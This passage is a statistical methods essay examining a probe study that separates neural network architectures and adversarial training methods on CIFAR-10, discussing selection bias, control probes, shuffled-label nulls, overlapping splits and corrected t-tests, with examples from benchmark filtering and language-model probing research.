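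Filtering made the questions harder. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, where guessing gives about 33%. When the tested model and the adversary had started from the same pretrained network, the tested model typically fell several places in the ranking. The weakest models had little or no room to fall, and none of these models rose. Training the two copies separately did not remove the bias, because they still shared many of the same weaknesses.

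The rankings also varied by adversary. Some of this variation is probably noise, since a few questions can reorder the models when all of them score between 35% and 45%. Stronger adversaries also left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison relied more on doubtful labels.

These models are now obsolete, but later work has found that filtering with one model still does not guarantee the same result with others. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered legal multiple-choice questions until one model, shown only the answer options, did no better than chance. It then gave the options alone to 11 other models from eight companies. Nine scored no better than their preference for certain answer positions would explain, but two scored higher, so a stronger model may be able to answer from the options alone even when the model used for filtering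 cannot.

Benchmark designers still screen questions this way. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, excluded any that AI could answer at the time, which helps explain why GPT-4o scored only 2.7% when the benchmark was released in early 2025, according to a University of Sydney article (2026). For *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, researchers generated 2,200 questions and sent human reviewers the 1,013 that at most two of four particular models had answered correctly. A low score for one of those four models therefore partly reflects the selection.

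*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, checks for this kind of bias by comparing 15 models from the five families that took part in the filtering with three models from other families. Two of the five families scored high, but they are also known for strong safety training, so the raw comparison could not isolate the effect of filtering. The paper therefore also subtracts each model's average and each question's average before comparing. A probe study could check more directly by measuring the separation once on images filtered by the full bank and once on images filtered by the discovery networks alone.

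A probe team might unintentionally select test images by outcome. Suppose it dropped the images on which the contrast probes had little effect, because those images seemed uninformative. Results on the remaining images would overstate the contrast probes' effect, with no comparable increase for the control probes.

### Training images and saved checkpoints

The discovery images come from the set on which Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani trained every network, including the held-out ones. The held-out networks still do not influence the choice of probes, because the researchers calculate the contrast from the discovery networks alone. But the contrast describes how those networks respond to images they were trained to classify. If transformers memorize their training images more than ResNets do, part of the contrast may reflect this, and the resulting probes will probably work less well on new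 images. This would usually make the held-out separation smaller, so it is a less serious concern than selection bias.

A team could split the test set, using for example 2,000 images for discovery and the other 8,000 for the final measurement, so that no network would have trained on either pool. The result would still depend on the training set that all the networks share. To deal with that, the team could train the discovery networks on one half of the training images and the held-out networks on the other, although all of them would probably be less accurate.

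The test images may also have affected the choice of checkpoints, the copies of a network saved at different points in training. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani stopped training the standard networks early based on "held-out" accuracy, and chose checkpoints of the adversarially trained networks by "held-out" robust accuracy, which is accuracy on images altered to mislead the network. They do not say which images they held out. CIFAR-10 comes with only a training set and a test set, so they may have used the test set. If so, the 128 images used to measure the probes could have affected which version of each network they kept.

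The effect on the architecture comparison is probably tiny. If a network's true accuracy is 95%, its measured accuracy on 10,000 images will be off by about 0.2 percentage points. The luckiest of 32 independent versions would look about 0.45 points too accurate, but checkpoints from the same training run are far from independent, so the bias should be smaller. The probes also don't measure accuracy on unwarped images.

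Robust accuracy depends on how a network reacts to small changes in an image, so choosing checkpoints by robust accuracy on the test set could make adversarially trained networks look slightly less sensitive on those images than on others. The standard networks would not have this bias, so it could affect the comparison between the two groups. Choosing checkpoints on a few thousand held-out training images would remove the problem, as would using the final checkpoint of every network.

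### Near-duplicate images

Separate pools can still contain nearly identical images. Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, looked for such pairs in CIFAR-10. They trained a small network on the training set, used its activations to find the training image most similar to each test image, and had one person inspect the pairs, starting with the closest. They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with a duplicate elsewhere in the test set, about 3.3% of the test images in total. None of the pairs were exact copies. In most pairs, both images came from the same original photograph but differed in color, position or scale.

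A 110-layer ResNet made no errors on the test images that had duplicates in the training set, but it misclassified 5.3% of the whole test set. Duplicates could matter for warp probes in particular, because training on a slightly shifted or stretched copy of a test image is in effect training on a warped version of it.

Duplicates probably have little influence on the probe experiment. About four of the 128 test images should have a duplicate in the training set. Even if the networks did not react at all to warps of those four, the average separation would be only about 3% too low. A duplicate could add to the selection bias only if it were among the 2,000 discovery images, which make up 4% of the training set. The chance that at least one of the 128 test images has a duplicate there is about one in seven.

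In medical imaging, the number of duplicates does not reliably predict their effect. *From benchmark to user*, an audit of a system for screening teeth and gums, found near-duplicates in the training set for 259 of 1,500 test images. Removing them barely changed the detection score, from 0.771 to 0.772, and the system did worse on the duplicated images than on the rest. In *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media*, a study of ear photographs, one data set had near-duplicates for 84 of 160 test images, and models performed significantly better on those than on the others. A search can also easily miss duplicates. In the dental audit, 135 of the 259 matched only after the researchers mirrored or rotated the image.

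Barz and Denzler published ciFAIR-10, a corrected CIFAR-10 test set in which new pictures replace the duplicates. Using it raised the error rates of six architectures by an average of 0.41 percentage points, and only two architectures swapped ranks. The training set is unchanged, so a probe study can switch to the corrected test images without retraining any networks.

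## Control probes and what the held-out results show

A positive held-out separation shows that the chosen warps affect the two groups differently. But other warps might separate the groups just as well, and an error in the procedure could produce a positive result. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani therefore derive three kinds of control probe from the same basis of warps and discovery data as the contrast-derived probes. They test all the probes on the same held-out networks and test images, at the same strengths and with both signs.

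### What each control rules out

To make random-contrast probes, the researchers draw random mixtures of the basis warps, calculate the contrast vᵀΔGv for each, and keep the mixtures with the highest and lowest values. This search is simpler than calculating eigenvectors, so the eigenvectors would be unnecessary if the random-contrast probes separated the groups just as well.

In this control, a random mixture that ranks high on the discovery networks often has a real contrast too, so it should separate held-out networks whenever the groups differ. The control therefore does not show what happens when the groups are the same. Suppose the groups differ in one of 32 directions and the measurements contain no noise. The best of 100 random mixtures will then typically have about 21% of the full contrast, and the best of 1,000 about 31%. Drawing more mixtures makes the control harder to beat,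 so researchers should report how many they drew.

Selection can also raise the scores of random directions in language models. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) took random directions in a model's activations, used validation data to pick the best of 17 layers, and tested how well the directions detected rule violations in separate cases. Their average AUROC was 0.714, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the paper uses 0.714 as the baseline for its own detector, which scored 0.952. On a sentiment task, selected random directions still scored 0.586 with 2,000 pairs of examples, so collecting more data did not remove the advantage.

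Pooled-sensitivity probes test whether the contrast-derived probes work only because they are powerful warps that disturb every network. The researchers use the sum of the two groups' sensitivity matrices to find directions to which the groups together respond strongly, then rank those directions by contrast. In the earlier example with two warps, the sum has the rows (10, 2) and (2, 15), and the direction with the largest combined response is (0.33, 0.94). Group A's squared response to it is 8.14 and group B's is 7.56, a difference of only 0.58, compared with 3 for the top eigenvector of the contrast.

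For the label-permutation null, the researchers shuffle the discovery networks' group labels, recalculate the contrast, and derive probes from it as usual. They then test these probes on held-out networks whose labels are correct. A large average separation would point to an error elsewhere in the procedure. For example, if the software applied the positive-side probes more strongly than the negative-side ones, the more fragile architecture would get higher scores regardless of which probes were used.

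*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on testing claims about how language models explain themselves, uses random directions to test whether a typical direction would produce the effect, and shuffled labels to test whether the fitting procedure would produce it without the real labels.

### Results for the two architectures

In the main setting, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani search 32 directions and use two probes per side. The table gives the average results over the ten splits.

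| Probes | Held-out separation | AUC for held-out networks |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-derived | 1.10 | 0.874 |
| Random-contrast | 0.43 | 0.795 |
| Pooled-sensitivity | 0.31 | 0.625 |
| Label-permutation null | 0.03 | 0.474 |

The contrast-derived probes separated the architectures more than every control did in all ten splits. The random-contrast probes also separated the architectures, as expected if the architectures really differ, but by less than half as much.

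The AUC is the same as the AUROC in the medical studies, computed here from the networks' average probe scores. Each split has 25 pairs, each with one held-out ResNet and one held-out transformer. An AUC of 0.874 corresponds to about 22 correctly ordered pairs, and 0.795 to about 20.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani treat the AUC only as supporting evidence because it comes from comparing a ResNet with a transformer, which differ in so many ways that many measurements could tell them apart. Even the random-contrast probes do so fairly well. The main claim is that a fixed set of warps keeps its effect on new images and new networks, and the separation measures this more directly. In the comparison of training methods, the researchers could also distinguish the groups by comparing sensitivity matrices, without warping any test images. Telling the groups apart is therefore weak evidence that the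 probes themselves are useful.

The AUC helps in interpreting the separations because it accounts for how much networks in the same group vary. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, the contrast-derived probes' AUC of 0.874 means that the group averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart. The gap is 1.2 standard deviations for the random-contrast probes and 0.5 for the pooled-sensitivity probes. Dividing each separation by its gap gives a within-group standard deviation of about 0.7 for the contrast-derived and pooled-sensitivity probes and 0.4 for the random-contrast probes. These figures are rough because they treat an average AUC as if it came from a single comparison.

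By this estimate, the contrast-derived probes separate the groups 2.6 times as far as the random-contrast probes do, but only 1.4 times as far relative to the spread within groups, so much of their advantage comes from producing stronger reactions. Strong reactions alone can't account for the result, however, because the pooled-sensitivity probes produce about as much spread within groups as the contrast-derived probes but separate the groups less than a third as far.

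Researchers could test this more directly by adjusting the probes to have equally strong overall effects. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) does this for activation steering, which changes a language model's behavior by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Vectors of equal length can have very different effects, so the paper adjusts the strength of each vector until it changes the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. In the probe experiment, every warp moves the points of the picture by the same root-mean-square distance, but some warps may damage the evidence for a class much more than others. The researchers could use the discovery networks to set each probe's strength so that every probe causes the same average loss of margin across both groups, and then repeat the held-out test.

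### Results for the training methods

The second experiment compares four training methods using only ResNet-18 networks. The table gives the held-out separation for all six pairs, again with 32 directions and two probes per side.

| | PGD | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard training** | 0.99 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| **PGD** | | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| **TRADES** | | | 0.22 |

The contrast-derived probes beat all three controls in comparisons of standard training with each adversarial method, and of TRADES with MART. They had no such advantage in the comparison of PGD with MART.

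The near-zero result is useful because the calculation returns probes for every pair of groups. Selection would have made the PGD and MART probes look effective on their own discovery networks, especially with only three networks per group. In the earlier example with 32 separate directions, that was enough to produce an apparent effect of 0.86 between identical groups. If the held-out networks had influenced the choice of probes, some of that bias would probably have made the held-out separation positive. The result of −0.01 is therefore evidence that the researchers kept the two sets of networks apart, and that the test does not produce a difference for every pair of groups.

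PGD and MART may still produce networks with different sensitivities, even though the probes separated them only weakly. Three discovery networks may be too few to find the right direction if the difference is small, and the search covers only smooth warps. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani also derived probes from two intermediate blocks of the networks, and the separation for this pair was weak there too, which makes it less likely that they looked at the wrong layer.

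Both smaller positive results involve TRADES. TRADES creates its altered training images using a measure of how far the network's output moves, while PGD training uses the classification error. This difference may explain why TRADES separates slightly from the other two methods, but the experiment does not test this.

### Shuffled labels keep part of the real contrast

Shuffling the labels does not completely remove the difference between the groups. Suppose there are five discovery networks of each architecture, and the shuffled group A contains k networks that really belong to A. It then also contains 5 − k networks from B, and the shuffled group B has the reverse. If a and b are the true average sensitivity matrices of the two architectures, the shuffled contrast is on average

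(k a + (5 − k) b)/5 − ((5 − k) a + k b)/5 = ((2k − 5)/5)(a − b)

The real contrast is a − b, so the shuffled contrast contains (2k − 5)/5 of it. This share is never zero, because 2k is even and 5 is odd. The 252 ways to choose five networks out of ten divide as follows.

| Networks in shuffled group A that really belong to A | Share of the real contrast | Number of groupings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
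| 1 | −0.6 | 25 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 25 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

In 79% of shuffles, the share is 0.2 or −0.2. With three discovery networks per group, as in the comparison of training methods, the share is 1/3 or −1/3 for 18 of the 20 possible groupings. Of the remaining two, one has the correct labels and the other has them exactly reversed.

Even a share of 0.2 matters, because scaling a matrix does not change its eigenvectors. In the example with two warps, the contrast has eigenvalues of 3 and −2. Multiplying it by 0.2 changes these to 0.6 and −0.4 but leaves the eigenvectors the same. The researchers apply every probe at 0.5 and 1.0 pixels whatever its eigenvalue, so the shuffled labels would produce exactly the same warped images as the real ones. Multiplying by −0.2 gives eigenvalues of −0.6 and 0.4, so the two eigenvectors change places. The probe score then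 changes sign, and a separation of 1.10 becomes −1.10.

In practice, shuffling reduces the real contrast but leaves chance differences between seeds about as large as before, which makes the real direction harder to recover. The formulas from the section on selection bias show how much of that direction a search would still recover. The table assumes 32 directions, with a real difference in only one, and gives contrasts in units of the noise level s. For negative shares, the results have the same size and the opposite sign.

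| True contrast in the best direction | True contrast of the real probe | Shuffled probe, share 0.2 | Shuffled probe, share 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| 32 | 31 | 7 | 29 |
| 64 | 64 | 52 | 63 |

A strong real difference widens the null distribution produced by shuffling the labels. With a true contrast of 16, most shuffles recover no contrast. At 32, the standard deviation across shuffles is about 15, nearly half the true contrast. At 64, a typical shuffle recovers about four-fifths as much contrast as the real labels do, in either direction.

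Training more networks would not solve this. As groups grow, shuffling leaves a smaller share of the real contrast, but the noise from seeds shrinks at about the same rate, so the search recovers the real direction about as well as before. An even number of discovery networks per group would help, because some shuffles would then cancel the real contrast exactly. With four per group, 36 of the 70 groupings put two networks of each architecture on each side. Using only these groupings would show the effect of noise alone, although they are not suitable for calculating a p-value.

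Luo and colleagues found the same problem with steering vectors. They averaged the differences in activations between paired examples to build a vector meant to make a language model less inclined to agree with users' mistakes. For their null, they reversed the sign of each difference at random before averaging. The resulting vectors average to zero over many repetitions, but 25% of the 320 they made had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). The cosines between 320 completely random vectors and the real one had a standard deviation of only 0.014.

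None of the random vectors changed the model's answers as much as the real vector did, but four of the sign-reversed vectors changed them more. All four had cosines above 0.8 with the real vector, so they were close copies of it. Luo and colleagues point out that this overlap does not invalidate a significance test based on such a null, but the test cannot distinguish the real vector from an unrelated one because many of the controls are related to it. They recommend publishing the distribution of cosines along with the result.

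### Why the null's spread matters

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani report an average of 0.03 for the label-permutation null but don't report its spread. The average had to be close to zero because every shuffle has a mirror image in which the two groups trade places. This reverses the sign of the contrast, which swaps the positive-side and negative-side probes and reverses the separation. If the scoring treats both sides alike, the average separation over all 252 groupings is therefore exactly zero, and the average AUC is exactly 0.5.

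The null probes would average near zero even if the researchers had tested them on the discovery networks, using the correct labels. An average near zero is a useful check for programming errors, but it doesn't show whether the held-out networks influenced the choice of probes. The PGD and MART pair is a better control in that respect because its construction doesn't force the result to be zero.

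Other studies also find averages near zero with a wide spread. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) compares two nulls, shuffled labels and random directions, in eight tests on language models' activations. Both nulls averaged about zero in every test, but the range containing 95% of the results was wider for shuffled labels in seven of the eight. In one test, the range was −0.147 to 0.141 for shuffled labels and −0.075 to 0.065 for random directions. The real effects were larger than all 100 shuffled results in every test, so the paper's conclusions still held.

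When a measure ignores the sign of a direction, positive and negative null results can't cancel. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a published measure of this kind, meant to show whether language models represent the fact that someone is testing them. The measure also uses the best layer, and this selection raises its values. Directions derived from shuffled labels scored 70% to 116% of the published values.

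The spread of the null scores can change how one reads two results with similar averages. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of its null for several classifiers of brain recordings. One classifier distinguished Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia with an AUROC of 0.687, against 0.498 ± 0.090 with shuffled diagnoses, and about one shuffle in 50 scored at least as high. Another analysis of the same distinction gave 0.670 against 0.517 ± 0.106, and about one shuffle in ten scored at least as high.

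A probe study should report the number of shuffles, the mean and standard deviation of their separations, the mean absolute separation, and the cosines between the shuffled and real probes. Large null separations reflect the real difference between the groups if they come from shuffled probes that closely resemble the real ones. If they come from unrelated probes, the held-out measurement is noisy, and a separation of 1.10 would be less impressive.

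Researchers should also state whether they shuffle the labels once per split or separately for each image class. The effects of separate shuffles partly cancel in an average over the ten classes, so the same networks could produce a much narrower null distribution.

### Measuring selection bias with shuffled labels

Researchers can see the selection bias by deliberately scoring the shuffled-label probes on the same discovery networks and images used to find them, and comparing the shuffled groups instead of the real ones. The true difference between these groups is usually small, so a large measured separation shows how much the search can produce by fitting noise.

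Researchers who work with activation probes already use a related check called a *control task*, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. A control task assigns random labels to the inputs, and a probe is trained to predict them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, the probe may be succeeding because it can fit almost any labels.

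A shuffled-label control should repeat every step that used the labels. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of what language models know, shuffles the labels and reruns the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layer. The resulting AUROCs averaged about 0.65, even though the labels were meaningless. The highest 5% were above roughly 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the model and the measure. A single shuffle gave 0.62 to 0.64, which would have understated the possible bias.

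The earlier estimate of 2.4 for the bias from searching all mixtures of 32 warps assumed idealized noise. The check would measure the bias for the actual networks and warps in units of the probe score, so it would also show how much of the bias in internal sensitivity carries over to the logit margin, which is hard to predict. Scoring the same probes on the same networks but with the test images would show how much of the bias comes from the networks alone.

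Some of the real contrast survives shuffling and would add to these results. Researchers can avoid this by using only one architecture. They could divide the ten ResNets at random into two groups of five, derive probes from the contrast between the groups, and score them on the same ten networks. Because all ten have the same recipe, any separation would be selection bias. Repeating this with the transformers would show whether their seeds vary more. Researchers can safely include the held-out networks here, as long as nobody uses the results to adjust the real probes.

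The researchers could also score the real probes on the discovery data and compare the result with 1.10. The drop would show how much a study without held-out data would have overstated the separation, though some of the drop might arise because every network was trained on the discovery images.

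## Testing the difference across splits

In all ten splits, the contrast-derived probes separated the two architectures more than every control did. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tested this with a paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test and got a p-value of 0.000977 against each of the three controls. This is weaker evidence than it would be from ten separate experiments, because every split divides the same 20 networks and measures them on the same images, so the ten results partly repeat each other.

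### The signed-rank test

For each split, the researchers subtract the control probes' separation from the contrast-derived probes' separation. The signed-rank test ranks these differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones.

Suppose three splits gave differences of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1. Their ranks by absolute size are 3, 2 and 1, so the positive ranks add up to 5. If the two kinds of probe were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, and the eight possible patterns of signs would be equally likely. Two of the eight give a sum of 5 or more, so the p-value is 2/8. The test is one-sided because it counts only results that favor the contrast-derived probes.

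With ten splits, there are 1,024 possible sign patterns. The highest possible sum is 55, which occurs only when all ten differences are positive, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,024, or 0.000977. The next smallest is 2/1,024, which occurs when only the difference smallest in magnitude is negative.

The reported p-value therefore means only that all ten differences were positive. It is the same for the random-contrast probes, which trailed by 0.67 on average, and the label-permutation null, which trailed by 1.07. It would be the same if every difference were 0.01. The same p-value appears in the comparison of standard training with each adversarial method. For TRADES and MART, the paper reports it as below 0.001, which with ten splits can only be 1/1,024.

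The test uses ranks, so a single extreme split can't dominate the result. It doesn't require the differences to be normally distributed, but it does assume they are independent of each other.

### Why the classes are averaged first

Each of the ten image classes has its own probes, so ten splits produce 100 results. Testing all 100 as separate pairs could give a p-value as low as 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani instead average the results across classes within each split, which leaves ten differences to test.

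This is the right choice because all ten classes in a split are measured on the same held-out networks. If one of the five held-out transformers is unusually fragile, it will probably affect the results for horses, trucks and most other classes.

Pseudoreplication means counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives the example of ten rats, split between a treatment and a control group, that each take a coordination test on three days. Treating the 30 scores as independent gives a p-value of 0.045. Using the same test statistic with the correct count of ten rats gives 0.069, which is no longer significant.

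The error can be far larger. In another of Lazic's examples, a researcher measures two rats ten times each to test whether they come from a population with an average of 50, which they do. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027, while averaging each rat's measurements first gives 0.287. Measuring the same two rats more times would make the wrong answer look even more certain without adding any information about other rats.

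Even a modest correlation between observations from the same unit can produce many false positives if a test treats them as independent. Lazic cites a calculation for two groups of ten observations each, with a correlation of 0.30 between observations in the same group. A test at the 5% level would find a false difference 37% of the time. Lazic found this mistake in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, and another 36% gave too little information to tell.

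Lazic recommends either averaging the measurements for each unit or using a statistical model that includes the units. Averaging over classes within each split takes the first approach, with the split as the unit. But the splits are also repeated measurements of the same 20 networks.

### How much the splits overlap

Each random split holds out five of the ten networks in each group. A network held out in one split has a one in two chance of being held out in another, so two splits share an average of 2.5 held-out networks per group. The other networks held out in one split were used to choose the probes in the other.

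Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani call their ten splits balanced but don't say how they drew them. Careful balancing would not reduce the overlap between splits much. The overlap is lowest when every network is held out exactly five times, and even then two splits share 2.2 networks per group on average.

Suppose the contrast-derived probes outperform the control probes by a different amount on each network. A split's result is based on averages of these amounts over its held-out networks. If two splits share half of their held-out networks, their results have a correlation of one half.

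Now suppose the two kinds of probe are equally good, and the ten differences are normally distributed with a correlation of one half between every pair. We can build such differences from eleven independent random numbers with the same normal distribution, U₀ to U₁₀, by setting

dᵢ = Uᵢ − U₀ for i = 1 to 10

Each difference has twice the variance of a single U. Any two differences share U₀, so their covariance is the variance of a single U, and their correlation is one half. All ten differences are positive exactly when U₀ is the smallest of the eleven numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so this happens with probability 1/11.

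Ten positive differences would therefore occur by chance about 9% of the time, not 0.1%. The table gives the probability for other correlations.

| Correlation between splits | Probability that all ten differences are positive by chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a false result about seven times as likely as the signed-rank test assumes. The same argument gives a correlation of 0.4 for the comparison of training methods, where each split holds out two of five networks per group.

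Adding splits makes the discrepancy worse. With 100 splits and a correlation of one half, all the differences would be positive by chance with probability 1/101, but the signed-rank test would give a p-value of 1/2¹⁰⁰.

The shared test images are another source of dependence. If they happen to suit the contrast-derived probes, the difference will be larger in every split, so the signed-rank test cannot show whether the advantage would hold on new images.

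All this weakens the p-value but leaves the measured effect unchanged. The average of ten overlapping results is no more biased than a single result, so 1.10 and 0.43 are still the best estimates of the two separations. They are less certain than estimates from ten independent splits. With a correlation of one half, the ten splits contain about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

### A t-test corrected for overlap

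Machine learning researchers face the same problem when they compare two learning algorithms by splitting one data set repeatedly into training and test parts. In 2003 Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio worked out the variance of an average over such splits, in a result that Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, restate and build on. If a single split's result has variance σ² and any two splits have correlation ρ, the average over S splits has variance

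σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/S)

Averaging across splits can reduce the variance only so far, as in Ling and colleagues' result for language models with correlated errors. With ρ = 0.5, the variance falls to 0.55σ² for ten splits and can never go below 0.5σ², so ten splits achieve nine-tenths of the possible reduction.

Nadeau and Bengio approximate ρ by the share of the data that each split uses for testing. This would be exact if the test results did not depend on which data each split used for training.

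The variance σ² also has to be estimated, and the spread among the splits underestimates it because it misses the error that all the splits have in common. If s is the standard deviation of the S results, s² is on average only σ²(1 − ρ). Correcting for this gives the corrected resampled t-test:

t = average difference / (s × √(1/S + n_test/n_train))

An ordinary t-test has only 1/S under the square root. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues, 2026) uses the corrected version to compare methods of predicting cognitive ability from brain scans. Each method has 200 scores, from 20 repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, so the ordinary test would use a variance factor of 1/200. Because each test fold is one-ninth the size of its training set, the corrected factor is 1/200 + 1/9, which is about 23 times as large.

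In a probe study, the networks serve as the data points and the discovery networks as the training set. With five discovery and five held-out networks per group, n_test/n_train is 1, so for ten splits the factor rises from 0.1 to 1.1. The table shows how large the average difference must be to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

| Test | Variance factor | Average difference needed, in units of s |
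|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t-test, ten splits | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Corrected, five discovery and five held-out networks | 1.10 | 1.92 |
| Corrected, three discovery and two held-out networks | 0.77 | 1.61 |

Ten positive differences may not be enough to pass the corrected test. Suppose the differences were 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Their average is 0.55 and their standard deviation is 0.30, a ratio of 1.82. The signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.000977, its minimum for ten differences, and an ordinary t-test gives about 0.0001, but the corrected test gives 0.06.

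The contrast-derived probes beat the random-contrast probes by 0.67 on average, so that result would pass only if the ten differences had a standard deviation below 0.35. The limit is 0.41 for the pooled-sensitivity probes and 0.56 for the label-permutation null. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani do not report these standard deviations, but other researchers could calculate them from the published code.

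The correction also matters for error bars. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani calculate 95% intervals for the comparison of training methods by resampling the ten split averages, which treats the splits as independent. By the same analogy, those intervals are only about a third as wide as they should be. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about cross-validation, where the standard deviation of the fold scores describes how much the folds differ but does not automatically measure the uncertainty of the result.

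### Limits of the analogy

Nadeau and Bengio were considering large sets of data points, whereas here each group has only ten networks. A probe study also samples two groups instead of one, and the search produces new probes in every split. The correlation could therefore be above or below one half.

It could be lower if the probes change a lot from split to split, because two splits that hold out the same network would then test it with different probes. Eve and colleagues found evidence of this effect when they measured how much larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of an average over several splits. With a fifth of the data used for testing, the formula predicts that averaging over 20 splits is as precise as using a single test set 4.2 times as large. Two simple methods came close to this in simulations, at 4.1 and 4.3, but some neural networks on real data reached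 about 11. The largest gains came from algorithms whose fit changes a lot from one training set to the next.

That measure leaves out differences in how good the trained models were, and those differences can raise the correlation. Eve and colleagues note that models trained on overlapping data tend to do well or badly together. The discovery sets in a probe study also overlap, so an unusually informative network can improve the probes in about half the splits. The shared images raise the correlation further if the claim is about images in general.

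No formula can fully solve this, because an error shared by all the splits does not show up in the spread among them. Nadeau and Bengio proved that, in general, no variance estimate built from sums of the individual test errors, their squares and their products is unbiased. The thresholds of 1.92 and 1.61 are therefore best used to check whether a result depends on treating the splits as independent.

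### The corrected test misses most real differences

Eve and colleagues tested how well the corrected t-test works on a medical task, identifying cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. They compared three convolutional networks in pairs at five training set sizes, for 15 comparisons in total. To find out which network was really better, they averaged over 50 repetitions of the experiment and scored the networks on about 245,000 extra images. The networks differed significantly in 14 of the 15 comparisons. They then checked how often the corrected test would have detected these differences in a single repetition, using up to 20 splits.

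The test produced few false positives. When the researchers compared each network with itself, the test detected a difference in at most 8% of repetitions with two splits and at most 6% with three to ten splits. The average was below 3%, and up to 5% would have been acceptable.

But it also missed nearly all the real differences. With 20 splits, it detected no difference in any of the 50 repetitions for nine of the 14 comparisons. The table shows one pair of networks, DenseNet121 and the less accurate WideResNet101_2.

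| Training images | Repetitions in which the 20-split average favored the better network | Repetitions in which the corrected test found the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 74% | 0% |
| 80 | 100% | 6% |
| 240 | 96% | 0% |
| 400 | 100% | 10% |
| 640 | 100% | 32% |

Ranking the networks by their averages usually gave the right order, even when the test found no significant difference. A non-significant result from the corrected test is therefore weak evidence that two kinds of probe are equally good.

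More splits would not have helped, because the variance factor can't fall below n_test/n_train, which was 0.25 here. That minimum is 1 when half the networks are held out, so a probe study that splits its networks this way needs an even clearer difference. The experiment's two-sided tests, which are somewhat stricter than one-sided ones, explain only a small part of the low detection rate.

The same study shows that counting wins and comparing averages can favor different models. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the star ratings of reviews. With 3,000 training reviews, BERT was slightly more accurate on average but beat XLM-RoBERTa in only 24% of single splits. XLM-RoBERTa usually won but sometimes failed badly. A signed-rank test mostly reflects the usual result, while an average separation also reflects the failures. A probe study should therefore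 publish the result of every split.

### Averaging over many splits

Economists have developed a more general theory for averages over repeated splits. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) proves that such an average follows a normal distribution in large samples, however complex the trained model is. The main condition is that the model approaches some limit as the data grow, however slowly. Researchers can then calculate an ordinary confidence interval for the average performance of the models they trained.

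The proof also shows an advantage of testing on both halves of the data. If researchers train on one half of their sample and test on the other, the variance of the result is twice what it would be if they could test on the whole sample. Averaging over ten random splits reduces this ratio to 1.1. Swapping the two halves and averaging the two results reduces it to 1, because every data point is then tested exactly once. A probe team can do the same by repeating each split with the discovery and held-out networks swapped, then averaging the two results.

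However, the ordinary interval can fail when researchers compare two models that perform about equally well. The error in each model's measured performance comes mainly from which data points were sampled. If the models make nearly the same predictions, those errors are nearly the same and cancel in the difference. The normal approximation doesn't describe the smaller error that remains, so the interval may be too narrow.

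This is a problem for testing whether one kind of probe is better than another, because the test has to be reliable when the two are equally good. Two sets of probes can be equally good without being alike, in which case the errors would not cancel. But random-contrast probes drawn from a very large number of mixtures would closely resemble the contrast-derived ones, so the errors could cancel.

Fava's solution is designed for comparing a new model with a simple baseline. It takes the result of each split separately, estimates how strongly the splits are correlated, and then tests whether the new model beats the baseline in any split. If it does, the researchers use the ordinary interval; otherwise, they extend it to include zero.

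Fava also measures how much a p-value depends on the random choice of splits. Suppose a researcher gets a p-value of 0.03, and the measure for a 5% chance is 0.04. A second researcher using the same data but new splits would have about a 5% chance of getting a p-value above 0.07. The first researcher should use more splits before calling the result significant.

These results support using many splits to estimate the size of an effect, but they are for large samples, so they don't justify a confidence interval based on ten networks per group. Each group of ten can be divided in 252 ways, and both groups together in 63,504 ways. A team could run several hundred of these divisions without training more networks. Repeating the analysis on the same networks would then give almost the same answer, although newly trained networks might give a different one.

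### Tests based on individual networks

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by treating each network as one observation. The simplest way is to use one split and score each held-out network once. The probes are then fixed before the test begins, and separately trained networks give independent scores. To compare two kinds of probe, researchers subtract each network's score on the control probes from its score on the contrast-derived probes, then compare the average difference in one group of networks with that in the other.

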